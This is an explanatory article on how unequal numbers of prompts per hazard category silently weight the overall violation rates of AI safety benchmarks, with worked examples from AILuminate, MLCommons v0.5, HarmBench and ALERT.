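# How unequal prompt counts weight hazards in AI safety benchmarks

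## What an overall violation rate is made of

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI system produces content that it should not. Its makers list the kinds of harm they care about, write prompts that invite each kind, send the prompts to the system and count the unsafe responses. They usually publish the result as one number, such as unsafe responses to 3% of the prompts, or as a grade computed from one. Buyers use these figures to compare products, and developers track them across releases.

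An overall violation rate is an average over very different hazards. A benchmark may contain hundreds of prompts that try to elicit slurs and a few dozen about nerve gas, and every prompt counts the same. The rate therefore depends both on how the model behaves and on how many prompts of each kind the benchmark happens to include. The effect of prompt counts is easy to overlook because the rate doesn't show them.

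Most safety benchmarks use percentages of this sort. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use a share of binary outcomes (safe or unsafe, refused or answered) as their main or only measure. They add that benchmark makers often pool these shares across different kinds of risk. One of their examples is HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests whose makers reported a single attack success rate, the share of attempts that drew out the harmful behaviour, across all its categories.

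### From a list of hazards to a score

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit association MLCommons, is a convenient example because *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 in detail. The benchmark is still in use. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard from AILuminate version 1.4 to decide what counts as a violating response.

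A safety benchmark starts with a list of hazard categories, the classes of harmful content or help that it tests for. AILuminate has twelve. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive). Another five concern nonphysical harm: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice, are hazards only in some applications.

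Each category has a written standard that separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. For example, a chatbot may describe indiscriminate weapons but may not enable, encourage or endorse making them. In the specialized advice category, a response violates the standard if it gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer. Each violation counts once, so a missing disclaimer adds as much to the total as a usable recipe for anthrax.

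MLCommons hired three main suppliers to write the prompts and asked them to imagine two sorts of user. One asks for the harmful thing outright, and the other knows a little about safety measures and puts the request in a misleading context. Each prompt belongs to one category. Unlike many benchmarks, AILuminate requires the same number of prompts in every category. None of the prompts comes from a recorded conversation with an unsuspecting user. Ghosh and colleagues explain that users' privacy and the nature of the prompts would make such conversations almost impossible to collect.

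The software then sends the prompts to the system under test. MLCommons' Q&A page *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines that system as the entire chatbot, including any filters, hidden instructions and settings. Changing any of these makes it a different system for the benchmark's purposes. Each test consists of one prompt and one response.

A judge marks each response as violating or not. In AILuminate, the judge is a group of language models, and a program combines their verdicts into one. MLCommons prepared some of these models with example responses that three human raters had labelled, taking the majority view as correct. It keeps the exact set of models secret so that developers cannot build the same judge into their products and score perfectly without being perfectly safe. The designers worried most about missing real violations, so they accepted many false alarms. Ghosh and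 colleagues conclude that the judge probably counts more unsafe responses than there are.

In the last step, AILuminate calculates the share of all responses that the judge marked as violating, then compares it with a reference system's share to assign an overall grade from Poor to Excellent.

Other benchmarks vary this method. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested models on 2,680 prompts, two per risk category in each of four languages, which works out to 335 categories. The judge, also a language model, gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, and the published table gives mean scores by category. The half mark is a refinement, but the basic method is still to have a judge score responses to prompts in each category and then average the scores.

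A yes-or-no mark records whether a response is unsafe, but not how serious the violation is. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety tests, illegal activities had the lowest average unsafe rate of seven broad categories under adversarial prompts (18.27%), but the highest rate of violations that a person could readily act on (13.28%). Ranking the categories by unsafe rate alone would therefore make illegal activities seem the least worrying.

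A chatbot that refuses everything commits no violations, so a low violation rate is good news only if the system is also useful. MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate does not test for usefulness.

### Rates, averages and shares

The violation rate is the share of a model's responses that the benchmark's judge marks as unsafe. The term is ambiguous without specifying which responses it includes and how they are averaged, so some notation helps.

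Suppose a benchmark has $K$ hazard categories. Category $k$ has $n_k$ prompts, and the judge marks $v_k$ of the responses to them as violating. The benchmark has $N = n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K$ prompts in total.

- The *category rate* is the violation rate on the prompts of one hazard category: $r_k = v_k / n_k$.
- The *pooled rate* is all violations divided by all prompts, ignoring categories: $P = (v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_K) / N$. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers also call it the micro-average.
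- The *equal-category average* is the plain mean of the category rates: $M = (r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K) / K$. Its other name is the macro-average.
- The *prompt share* is a category's number of prompts divided by the benchmark's total: $s_k = n_k / N$.

A category's violation rate measures how often the prompts in that category draw violating responses, whatever type of harm the responses contain. For example, a prompt meant to elicit defamation might draw a response that contains no defamation but helps with fraud. AILuminate still counts that violation under defamation because the prompt came from that category. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations. If the judge sorted responses by the harm they contain, the category rates would change but the total number of violations would stay the same.

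If a model had the same rate in every category, the pooled rate and the equal-category average would coincide and nobody would need to tell them apart. Real category rates are rarely so uniform. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for testing models within particular applications, gives an overall rate of 7.0%. Behind it stand 3.0% for misinformation, 3.9% for violence and 14.1% for sexual content. No category is anywhere near 7%. (Here 7.0% is also the plain mean of the three, so the equal-category average would have come out the same.)

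AILuminate's published grade boundaries also indicate that violation rates differ by hazard. In MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the grade of Poor begins at 33.3% violating responses for hate and 73.2% for indiscriminate weapons. These boundaries are three times the rates of the reference system, a composite of two small models with openly available weights. The reference system's rates are therefore about 11% for hate and 24% for weapons. The two models were among the safest small models that MLCommons tested, but they still gave violating answers to weapons prompts roughly twice as often as to hate prompts.

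### Thirty-four violations in a thousand

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 prompts, of which 700 are on hate, 250 on fraud and 50 on weapons. Model A, a hypothetical model, has violation rates of 2% on hate, 4% on fraud and 20% on weapons.

| Hazard category | Prompts | Prompt share | Category rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 700 | 70% | 2% | 14 |
| Fraud | 250 | 25% | 4% | 10 |
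| Weapons | 50 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 100% | | 34 |

The pooled rate is 34 / 1,000, or 3.4%. The equal-category average is (2% + 4% + 20%) / 3, or 8.7%, which is about two and a half times as high. Both are calculated from the same judge verdicts on the same 1,000 responses from one model.

Model A's violation rates of 3.4% and 8.7% are both correct, but they weight the prompts differently. The model gave 34 violating responses to 1,000 prompts, so a prompt drawn at random from the whole set has a 3.4% chance of being one that got a violating response. If we first pick one of the three categories, each with the same chance, and then draw a prompt from it, the chance is 8.7%. It is higher because one in five responses to weapons prompts is a violation, and those prompts now make up a third of the draws instead of one in twenty.

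Which rate is appropriate depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know how many violations to expect from another run of the same 1,000 prompts needs the pooled rate. A reviewer who considers hate, fraud and weapons equally important requirements has reason to prefer the equal-category average. If "3.4% unsafe" appears without a label saying which rate it is, a reader may mistake it for a general property of model A.

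Neither 3.4% nor 8.7% estimates how often the chatbot's users will get a violating answer, unless they happen to send requests in the same proportions as the benchmark or spread them evenly over the three hazards. Yu and colleagues make this point about raw refusal rates, which describe how a model behaves under one fixed distribution of prompts and are hard to interpret as evidence about deployment.

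*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) uses prompts that trained annotators wrote to cover four categories of harm at four levels of severity, and it states that the collection does not estimate how common each harm is in natural traffic. This is a reasonable way to build a test, since one that copied real traffic might contain hardly any prompts about rare but terrible harms. However, the proportions in the collection reflect the designers' aim of covering these categories and severity levels, and an average over the collection is weighted by those proportions.

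### Where the proportions come from

Sometimes the proportions depend on what source material was available. *ICAT* (2026) tests how well video-generating models predict physical accidents, so its scores are not violation rates, but its case counts raise the same problem. Of its 909 cases, 291 concern heat and fire and 27 concern lasers and radiation, a ratio of nearly eleven to one. The paper attributes these counts to the source pool and to how the benchmark was constructed, and warns against reading them as the frequencies of real incidents.

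Prompt sets at leading AI companies can be lopsided too. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on training models to give safe partial help instead of flat refusals, more than half of the safety prompts are in one category, "Illicit". The rest are split among erotic content, hate and sensitive topics. An overall average would therefore mostly reflect how models handle illicit requests, but the paper also reports results for each category.

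A weight can also be a deliberate choice. The score in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. The benchmarking firm counts refusals more heavily because, it says, almost everybody condemns the harms in the test. Since the firm states its reason, critics can challenge it directly. This weighting balances caution against usefulness, but it does not settle how much one hazard should count against another.

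The invented benchmark's counts of 700, 250 and 50 prompts have no such reason behind them. Perhaps hate prompts were easy to write, or an older dataset already had plenty of them, or the team's only chemist lacked the time to write more weapons prompts. Hate has fourteen times as many prompts as weapons, and model A's 3.4% depends on that ratio even if nobody chose it as a weighting.

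## Why prompt counts act as weights

The pooled rate is an average of the category rates, weighted by each category's share of the prompts. Model A's benchmark has fourteen times as many hate prompts as weapons prompts, so the hate rate has fourteen times the weight of the weapons rate in the pooled 3.4%.

### The pooled rate as a weighted average

The category rate is $r_k = v_k / n_k$, so category $k$ contributes $v_k = n_k r_k$ violations. Putting this into the definition of the pooled rate gives

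$$P = \frac{v_1 + \dots + v_K}{N} = \frac{n_1 r_1 + \dots + n_K r_K}{N} = s_1 r_1 + \dots + s_K r_K.$$

The shares $s_k = n_k / N$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they can serve as the weights in a weighted average. For model A, the weighted average is 0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.4% + 1.0% + 1.0% = 3.4%. A category's *implicit weight* is the weight its prompt share gives it in the pooled rate, without anyone having chosen it.

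Some benchmark makers write the weights out. Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *ALERT*, presented a collection of more than 45,000 harmful prompts in 32 categories. They score safety instead of violations, so a category's score $S_k$ is the share of safe responses, or $1 - r_k$. They define the overall score as

$$S = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N} \, S_k,$$

and describe it as a weighted average of the category scores. Since $S_k$ is the number of safe responses divided by $n_k$, the two $n_k$ cancel and the formula reduces to all safe responses divided by all prompts. A developer who just counts safe responses and divides by the total is therefore using ALERT's weights, whether or not the formula ever appears in the write-up.

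If only one category's rate changes, the pooled rate changes by that amount times the category's share of prompts: $\Delta P = s_k \, \Delta r_k$. Suppose model A's developer can either cut the hate rate from 2% to 1% or cut the weapons rate from 20% to 10%. The first option removes seven violations and lowers the pooled rate by 0.7 points. The second removes five and lowers it by 0.5 points. A developer who wants a lower pooled rate would choose the first option, even though the second would stop the model from helping with one in ten weapons requests.

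A category's share of the prompts also caps how much it can raise the pooled rate. If model A complied with every weapons prompt, its pooled rate would be 7.4%, and its developer could still announce that it was safe on more than 92% of prompts.

Unequal counts do not always move the total. The gap between the pooled rate and the equal-category average is

$$P - M = \sum_{k} \left( s_k - \frac{1}{K} \right) (r_k - M).$$

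Each term multiplies how oversized a category is by how far its rate exceeds the plain mean. The gap is zero if all categories have the same number of prompts, if they all have the same rate, or if the terms cancel. It is positive when the model does worst in the large categories and negative when it does worst in the small ones, as model A does.

Tedeschi and colleagues reported an overall safety score of 77.86% for Zephyr, a small open model, which is a pooled violation rate of 22.1%. The plain mean of its 32 category scores is 80.3%, so its equal-category violation rate is 19.7%. This leaves a positive gap of 2.4 points, evidently because Zephyr did worse in the categories with more prompts. For OLMo, another open model in the same table, the two rates differ by less than a tenth of a point.

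Leaving out a category is also a choice of weights, because it sets that category's weight to zero and scales up all the others in proportion. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that cannabis is legal in some countries, and that a user there can drop the cannabis prompts, which raises most models' overall scores.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how researchers measure the success of attacks on models, recommends that reports explain how they average their results.

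### How hate came to fill 63% of a benchmark

AILuminate's predecessor is an extreme case. In April 2024 MLCommons published a trial version of its safety benchmark, with 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories, to get feedback on the method. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) documents the benchmark's construction in enough detail to trace where the counts came from, and warns against using this version to assess real systems.

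Human experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb". A program then inserted each fragment into templates to form complete prompts, such as a question about how to do it, a question about whether to do it, or a statement that the user intends to do it. For each hazard, the table gives the number of fragments, the number of prompts, and the violation rate of the reference model against which MLCommons graded other systems. The last column is the hazard's share of prompts times that rate, which is the amount the hazard adds to a pooled violation rate.

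| Hazard category | Fragments | Prompts | Prompt share | Reference rate | Share × rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 100 | 27,250 | 63.2% | 1.3% | 0.82 |
| Violent crimes | 105 | 5,110 | 11.9% | 0.5% | 0.06 |
| Nonviolent crimes | 120 | 2,530 | 5.9% | 0.7% | 0.04 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 110 | 2,290 | 5.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 100 | 2,050 | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0.04 |
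| Sex-related crimes | 100 | 2,050 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.14 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 90 | 1,810 | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.04 |
| All | 725 | 43,090 | 100% | | 1.16 |

A one-point change in the hate rate moves the pooled rate 15 times as much as a one-point change in the suicide and self-harm rate. The experts' own work was less lopsided, with hate supplying 100 of the 725 fragments, slightly less than one seventh.

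The imbalance arose when the program filled in the templates. Some hate templates had an extra slot for the name of a protected group, so a single fragment produced a separate prompt for each group. Sex-related crimes had as many fragments as hate, but for a malicious user asking how to do something harmful, the program made 200 prompts about sex-related crimes and 5,000 about hate. Overall, each hate fragment produced 272 prompts on average, compared with about 20 for each fragment about sex-related crimes. The number of prompts about violent crimes grew in the same way, though much less, because those templates had slots for terrorist groups and individual terrorists.

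If hate fragments had multiplied only as fast as those on sex-related crimes, hate would have had 2,050 prompts and a share of 11.5%.

A benchmark should test many groups because a model might refuse to insult one religion and readily insult another, and a benchmark with a single group name would miss the difference. Vidgen and colleagues say they used many prompts to cover many kinds of interaction and to test robustness with variations. These are good reasons for measuring the hate rate with many prompts, though near-copies of a prompt add less information than their number suggests. They don't justify giving hate more weight than the six other hazards combined, which happens when somebody pools the results.

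A single figure can summarise how uneven a set of prompt shares is. The *effective number of categories* is

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_K^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two prompts drawn at random with replacement belong to the same category. With $K$ equal categories, this chance is $1/K$, so the effective number is $K$. If all prompts are in one category, the effective number is 1. Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure market concentration.

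For the 43,090 prompts in v0.5, the sum is 0.427 and the effective number of categories is 2.3. A pooled rate over these seven categories is therefore as concentrated as a pooled rate over two or three categories of equal size. The same calculation on the 725 fragments gives an effective number of 6.95, so almost all of the drop from seven comes from the templates.

The v0.5 paper gives the reference model's overall violation rate as 1.2%. Pooling the category rates in the table gives 1.16%, which rounds to 1.2%. Averaging them equally gives only 1.09%, and rounding in the individual rates is too small to explain the difference. The overall figure therefore looks like a pooled rate. This is only an inference, because MLCommons had three candidate reference models and used the least safe of them for each hazard, so the seven rates may not all belong to one model.

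Hate accounts for about 70% of the pooled violation rate of 1.16%. Sex-related crimes had by far the highest violation rate, 3.0%, but account for only about an eighth of the pooled rate. The pooled rate is still close to the equal-category average because the reference rate for hate happens to be near the mean of all seven categories. If the rates for hate and sex-related crimes had been swapped, to 3.0% and 1.3% respectively, the equal-category average would have stayed at 1.09%, but the pooled rate would have risen to 2.2%.

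MLCommons graded each system in each of the seven categories and took the lowest grade as the overall grade, so a category's size did not affect the overall grade. The weights do matter to anyone who reuses the prompts and reports a plain percentage over all of them, or who quotes an overall figure like the 1.2%.

The identity holds however the prompts are divided, so a pooled rate also implicitly weights features other than the hazard. Each v0.5 prompt imitates a malicious user (85.8% of prompts), a typical user (11.7%) or a vulnerable user, such as someone at risk of self-harm (2.5%). Vidgen and colleagues report that many systems responded unsafely more often to malicious and vulnerable users than to typical ones. A pooled rate would mostly reflect responses to malicious users, and unsafe responses to vulnerable users alone could worsen it by at most 2.5 percentage points.

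### Other sources of unequal counts

Templates can also raise the counts of small categories. Tedeschi and colleagues started with messages from an earlier exercise in which testers were asked to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Many of the messages were harmless, so the researchers used keyword lists and an automatic classifier to select those that fit one of their 32 categories. About 10,000 prompts remained, but some categories had very few, so the researchers used templates to bring every category up to at least 100. This minimum guarantees some coverage of each hazard, but above it the counts still depend heavily on what the testers chose to try and which of their messages the keywords matched.

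Real users don't spread their requests evenly either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, uses 200 harmful prompts in 14 hazard categories. Of these, 140 are divided evenly, with ten per category. The other 60 come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, to preserve the patterns of natural use. The harmful requests in that collection are mostly about hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation, so the study capped each category to stop any one from dominating. Even with the caps, those three hazards have 24 or 25 prompts each, while seven others, including indiscriminate weapons and election misinformation, have ten each.

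Older datasets pass their proportions on to newer ones. The most systematic evidence comes from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed ten earlier safety datasets. These used incompatible lists of hazards, so the researchers drew up a common list of 44 topics and had GPT-4 assign every prompt to one of them. The prompts were heavily concentrated on hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes. Self-harm had less than a third as many prompts as fraud, and crimes against animals and violations of personal privacy were also scarce. Xie and colleagues argue that a failure on a scarce topic can be just as severe as one on a common topic. GPT-4 will have misclassified some prompts, but a modest error rate could not explain a threefold difference.

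Filtering tends to leave even fewer prompts on topics that already had few. Xie and colleagues needed only ten prompts for each of the 44 topics, but after they removed low-quality and duplicate prompts from the older collections, many topics had too few left for a balanced test. They wrote new prompts to fill the gaps.

Merging datasets can undo such balancing. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) combines 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from BeaverTails-Eval, 500 from a related BeaverTails collection and 200 from XSTest. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts for each of its 44 topics, while BeaverTails-Eval averages 50 for each of its 14 categories. A topic that appears only in SORRY-Bench therefore gets an implicit weight of about 0.5% in the merged set, while a typical BeaverTails-Eval category gets at least 2.7%, only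 because it has more prompts.

Designers sometimes set quotas for something other than hazards. *HarmBench* (2024) divides the text part of its benchmark by type of test, with 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 requests that come with a passage of context. Copyright is also one of the benchmark's seven hazard categories, so it ended up as the largest. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) lists the counts for all seven: 100 for copyright, 67 for cybercrime, 65 each for misinformation and illegal activities, 56 for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, 25 for harassment and 22 for general harm. A one-point change in the copyright score therefore moves the overall score nearly twice as much as a one-point change in the score for chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

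Benchmark designers can choose equal counts. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous medical questions, has 110 prompts in each of ten categories. The table compares it with other sets in use in 2026 and with v0.5.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Categories | Largest share | Smallest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.5 | 43,090 | 7 | 63.2% | 4.2% | 2.3 |
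| HarmBench (text) | 400 | 7 | 25.0% | 5.5% | 5.9 |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 200 | 14 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 12.0 |
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | 1,100 | 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 44 |

Most of these sets have far more even prompt counts than v0.5, which is best seen as an outlier that makes the weighting easy to trace. Moderate imbalance can still matter, as the example of HarmBench's copyright prompts shows below.

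The effective number also does not count hazards that a benchmark leaves out, which have a weight of zero. MLCommons had identified 13 hazard categories by v0.5 but tested seven, so the other six, including defamation and privacy, could not affect any result. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on a survey of existing ones, finds that safety benchmarks still differ markedly in how they distribute prompts across hazards and that some have gaps in coverage.

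### Judge errors carry the same weights

Prompt shares weight the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones. If an error shifts the measured rate in category $k$ by $e_k$, the pooled rate shifts by $s_k e_k$.

If the judge wrongly marks 5% of model A's 686 acceptable responses to hate prompts as violations, it adds about 34 false alarms. This doubles the number of recorded violations and raises the pooled rate from 3.4% to 6.8%. If it instead wrongly marks 5% of the 40 acceptable responses to weapons prompts, it adds only two false alarms, and the pooled rate rises from 3.4% to 3.6%.

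Errors of this size are realistic. For v0.5, MLCommons used LlamaGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, as the judge. Human annotators checked 660 responses that it had flagged and agreed with it on 358. Vidgen and colleagues considered the sample too small to measure accuracy for each hazard, so it remained unknown how accurate the judge was on hate, where its errors would have affected a pooled rate the most.

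In Zhang's experiment, for example, the judge was always the same language model and only its instructions varied. Twelve versions worded the same definition of harm differently, and the judge applied each one to six models' responses to HarmBench's 400 text prompts. Between the most lenient and the strictest wording, the measured rate on copyright prompts changed by 39.6 points. The rate for misinformation, the next most sensitive category, changed by 5.4 points, and the rate for harassment did not change.

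Copyright has 100 of the 400 prompts, so a 39.6-point change in its rate moves the pooled rate by 0.25 × 39.6, or 9.9 points. The same change on harassment, which has 25 prompts, would move it by 2.5 points. A reader who saw a model's pooled rate rise by ten points between two reports might suspect that the model had become much more dangerous, even if only the wording of the judge's copyright instructions had changed.

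Zhang suggests that copyright is so sensitive because people can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase, for example, is a violation. The study has no human labels, so it cannot determine which wording is right. HarmBench's own procedure avoids much of the ambiguity by checking copyright responses with a text-matching program that looks for the protected text itself. It uses a language model only for the other categories. Researchers who apply a language-model judge to all 400 prompts therefore change the standard for a quarter of them. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on copyright responses. Their language-model judges flagged 21% of the responses, and the text-matching program flagged none. Because copyright prompts make up 25% of the total, that difference changes the pooled rate by about five percentage points.

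## When the weights decide which model looks safer

Suppose a second model, B, answers the same 1,000 prompts as model A. It does worse on hate, equally well on fraud and much better on weapons.

| Hazard category | Prompts | Model A | Model B | A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 700 | 2% | 5% | −3 |
| Fraud | 250 | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Weapons | 50 | 20% | 2% | +18 |
| Pooled rate | 1,000 | 3.4% | 4.6% | −1.2 |
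| Equal-category average | | 8.7% | 3.7% | +5.0 |

Model B gives 35 violating responses on hate, 10 on fraud and 1 on weapons, a total of 46 compared with model A's 34. Model A therefore looks safer by the pooled rate. Weighting the categories equally is enough to reverse the order, because model B's average rate is then less than half of model A's.

### The tipping point

Let $w_h$, $w_f$ and $w_w$ be the weights on hate, fraud and weapons. Model A's overall rate minus model B's is

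$$D = -3\,w_h + 0\,w_f + 18\,w_w$$

percentage points. Model A ranks safer when $D$ is negative, which happens when $18\,w_w < 3\,w_h$, or $w_w < w_h / 6$. So model A ranks safer only while the weight on weapons is below one sixth of the weight on hate. In the pooled rate it is one fourteenth, and in the equal-category average the two weights are equal.

With 700 hate prompts, the ranking flips between 116 and 117 weapons prompts. If the benchmark had included 67 more weapons prompts and the rates had stayed the same, model B would have come out slightly ahead.

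Adding fraud prompts can't change which model leads, because both models have the same rate on them. It only shrinks the difference between their pooled rates. With 10,000 extra fraud prompts, the pooled rates would be 3.9% and 4.1%, and model A would still lead.

The tipping point is also an exchange rate between hazards. Calling model A safer overall requires believing that one percentage point on hate matters more than six points on weapons. That is hard to defend if the weapons prompts are about nerve gas, yet the pooled rate gives one point on hate the same weight as 14 points on weapons.

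### What a common set of weights can do

To generalise the example, let $d_k = r_k^A - r_k^B$ be the difference between two models' rates in category $k$. If we average both models' rates with the same non-negative weights $w_k$, which add up to 1, the overall difference is $D = \sum_k w_k d_k$.

If model A is at least as good as model B in every category, no set of weights applied to both models can make A look worse. Every $d_k$ is then zero or negative, and the weights are never negative, so the weighted sum $D$ can't be positive. The models tie only if all the weight falls on categories where their rates are equal.

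**Range.** *The overall difference always lies between the smallest and the largest category difference. If the category differences have both signs, some weights favour each model.* Let $m$ be the smallest $d_k$ and $M$ the largest. Since the weights add up to 1,

$$m = \sum_k w_k m \;\le\; \sum_k w_k d_k \;\le\; \sum_k w_k M = M.$$

Putting all the weight on the category with the smallest difference gives $D = m$, and putting it all on the one with the largest gives $D = M$. Splitting the weight between those two categories can give any value in between. If $m$ is negative and $M$ is positive, the first choice favours model A and the second favours model B. In both cases, giving every other category a small enough positive weight leaves the sign of $D$ unchanged.

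In the example, $D$ can be anything from −3 to +18 points depending on the weights, so model A can lead by at most 3 points and model B by at most 18.

A related bound shows how far the weights have to move before the order can change. Suppose someone replaces the weights $w$ with $w'$, and let $T = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |w'_k - w_k|$ be the total weight that moves from some categories to others. Each unit of weight that moves changes $D$ by at most $M - m$, so

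$$|D' - D| \le T\,(M - m).$$

Changing the weights therefore cannot reverse a lead larger than $T(M - m)$, but it may reverse a lead that is small compared with $M - m$, the spread of the category differences. In the example, going from the pooled rate to the equal-category average moves about 37% of the weight, and $M - m$ is 21 points, so $D$ could shift by up to 7.7 points. It shifts by 6.2, far more than model A's lead of 1.2.

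The disagreement over models A and B is about how much hate and weapons should count, and more data of the same kind won't settle it. It isn't a Simpson's reversal, in which one system has the lower rate in every category but the higher pooled rate, because model A isn't better in every category. The no-reversal result also rules out a Simpson's reversal whenever both models' rates have the same weights.

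Two models given the same prompts can still have slightly different weights if some responses are left out of their rates. *Who Judges the Judges?*, for example, excludes the 465 of its 37,660 responses that are labeled "disputed". These may not be spread evenly over models and types of prompt, so the weights can differ between models. The effect is small because the excluded responses are only about 1% of the data.

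### How often category orders conflict

Weights can reverse the order of two models only if the models *cross*, meaning that each is better than the other in at least one category. How often models cross in practice has to be measured.

The most direct test measured general ability rather than safety. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks that uses a classifier to label every question by subject, required skill and whether it is specific to a culture. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English questions and ranked them within each category. The median model's best and worst ranks were five places apart across the six subjects, three across skills and two across cultural specificity. Between the science and "art and sports" rankings, 29.5% of model pairs changed order.

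They then drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, 100 times each. One method drew at random and another balanced the subjects. The other two copied the subject mix of MixEval, a general benchmark, and of Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Models' average scores varied by a mean of 3.4 points across the four methods. Qwen3-Next-80B came first in English under three of them, but Qwen3-30B beat it under the Chatbot Arena mix, 74.4% to 72.7%. Qwen3-30B is almost ten points better on technology and somewhat worse on the humanities and social sciences. The humanities and social sciences make up only a quarter of the Chatbot Arena mix but more than half of MixEval.

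Much of the ranking stayed the same, however. Under every method, the same four models ranked lowest in English and the same three ranked highest in Korean. The classifier assigns the right subject about 87% of the time, which makes some of the category results less accurate. But when the researchers added more labelling errors, the share of reversed pairs fell, so mislabelling seems to hide more reversals than it creates.

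*Who Judges the Judges?* recently tested four models on 538 plain Chinese prompts about harmful topics, written for the study, and 8,877 disguised versions of them. The disguises used 21 methods, such as role-play, encoding and acrostics. On the disguised prompts, Kimi-K2.5 had the highest unsafe rate in six of seven risk categories, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest in the seventh, sexual and vulgar content. Enough weight on that category would therefore make DeepSeek look less safe than Kimi.

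They also cross between plain and disguised prompts, which aren't hazard categories but obey the same arithmetic.

| Model | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.93% | 11.68% | 11.06% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.12% | 13.65% | 12.91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.35% | 24.87% | 23.63% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.86% | 30.05% | 28.43% |

Kimi is 1.5 points better than DeepSeek on plain prompts and 5.2 points worse on disguised ones, so it looks safer only if plain prompts carry more than about 78% of the weight. They carry 5.7% in the benchmark, which has 12 or 21 disguised versions of each plain prompt. Someone choosing a chatbot for users who rarely disguise their requests might well want a weight above 78%. However, the evidence for Kimi's advantage on plain prompts is weak, because it rests on 10 unsafe answers from Kimi and 18 from DeepSeek to the same 538 prompts.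 The other five pairs of models rank the same way on both kinds of prompt, so changing the weights cannot change their order.

The mix of techniques used to disguise prompts also affects which model looks safer. Kimi gave unsafe answers to 59.6% of prompts that assigned it a persona with no regard for norms, while DeepSeek was more susceptible to requests for output formatted as code and to encoded text.

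Two other safety sources report enough category rates to compare every pair of models. Yu and colleagues reproduce refusal rates on four hazard categories of AIR 2024, a benchmark of risky requests, for 20 models from 2024 or earlier. Tedeschi and colleagues give safety scores in ALERT's 32 categories for ten models of similar age. The table adds BenchHub's six English subjects for comparison. A tie in a category doesn't count as a conflict.

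| Source of the category rates | Categories | Pairs of models | Pairs with one order throughout | Pairs that cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 4 | 190 | 161 | 29 (15%) |
| Tedeschi and colleagues | 32 | 45 | 31 | 14 (31%) |
| *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* | 6 | 105 | 67 | 38 (36%) |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a pair has more opportunities to cross in 32 categories than in four. Some crossings are also due to chance, especially in categories with few prompts. Even so, most pairs in all three sources keep the same order whatever common weights these categories are given.

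In one of the 29 crossing pairs in AIR 2024, a single category overturns the result. In the table, every response that isn't a refusal counts as a failure, which is a cruder measure than a judge's verdict.

| Model | Self-harm | Hate | Sexual content | Violence | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.2% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 17.8% | 19.8% | 20.7% | 17.1% |

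Opus is better in three of the four categories and has the lower mean failure rate, but Llama is 11.4 percentage points better on sexual content. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, Llama looks safer once sexual content has more than 37% of the total. Yu and colleagues multiply each category's failure rate by how often the topic comes up in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Across their four categories, this gives sexual content about 86% of the weight, and the overall failure rate is 19.8% for Llama and 28.9% for Opus.

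Yu and colleagues write that their adjustment preserves model rankings. It always does so within one category, because it multiplies every model's rate by the same number. But adding the categories together can change the ranking, as it does for Opus and Llama.

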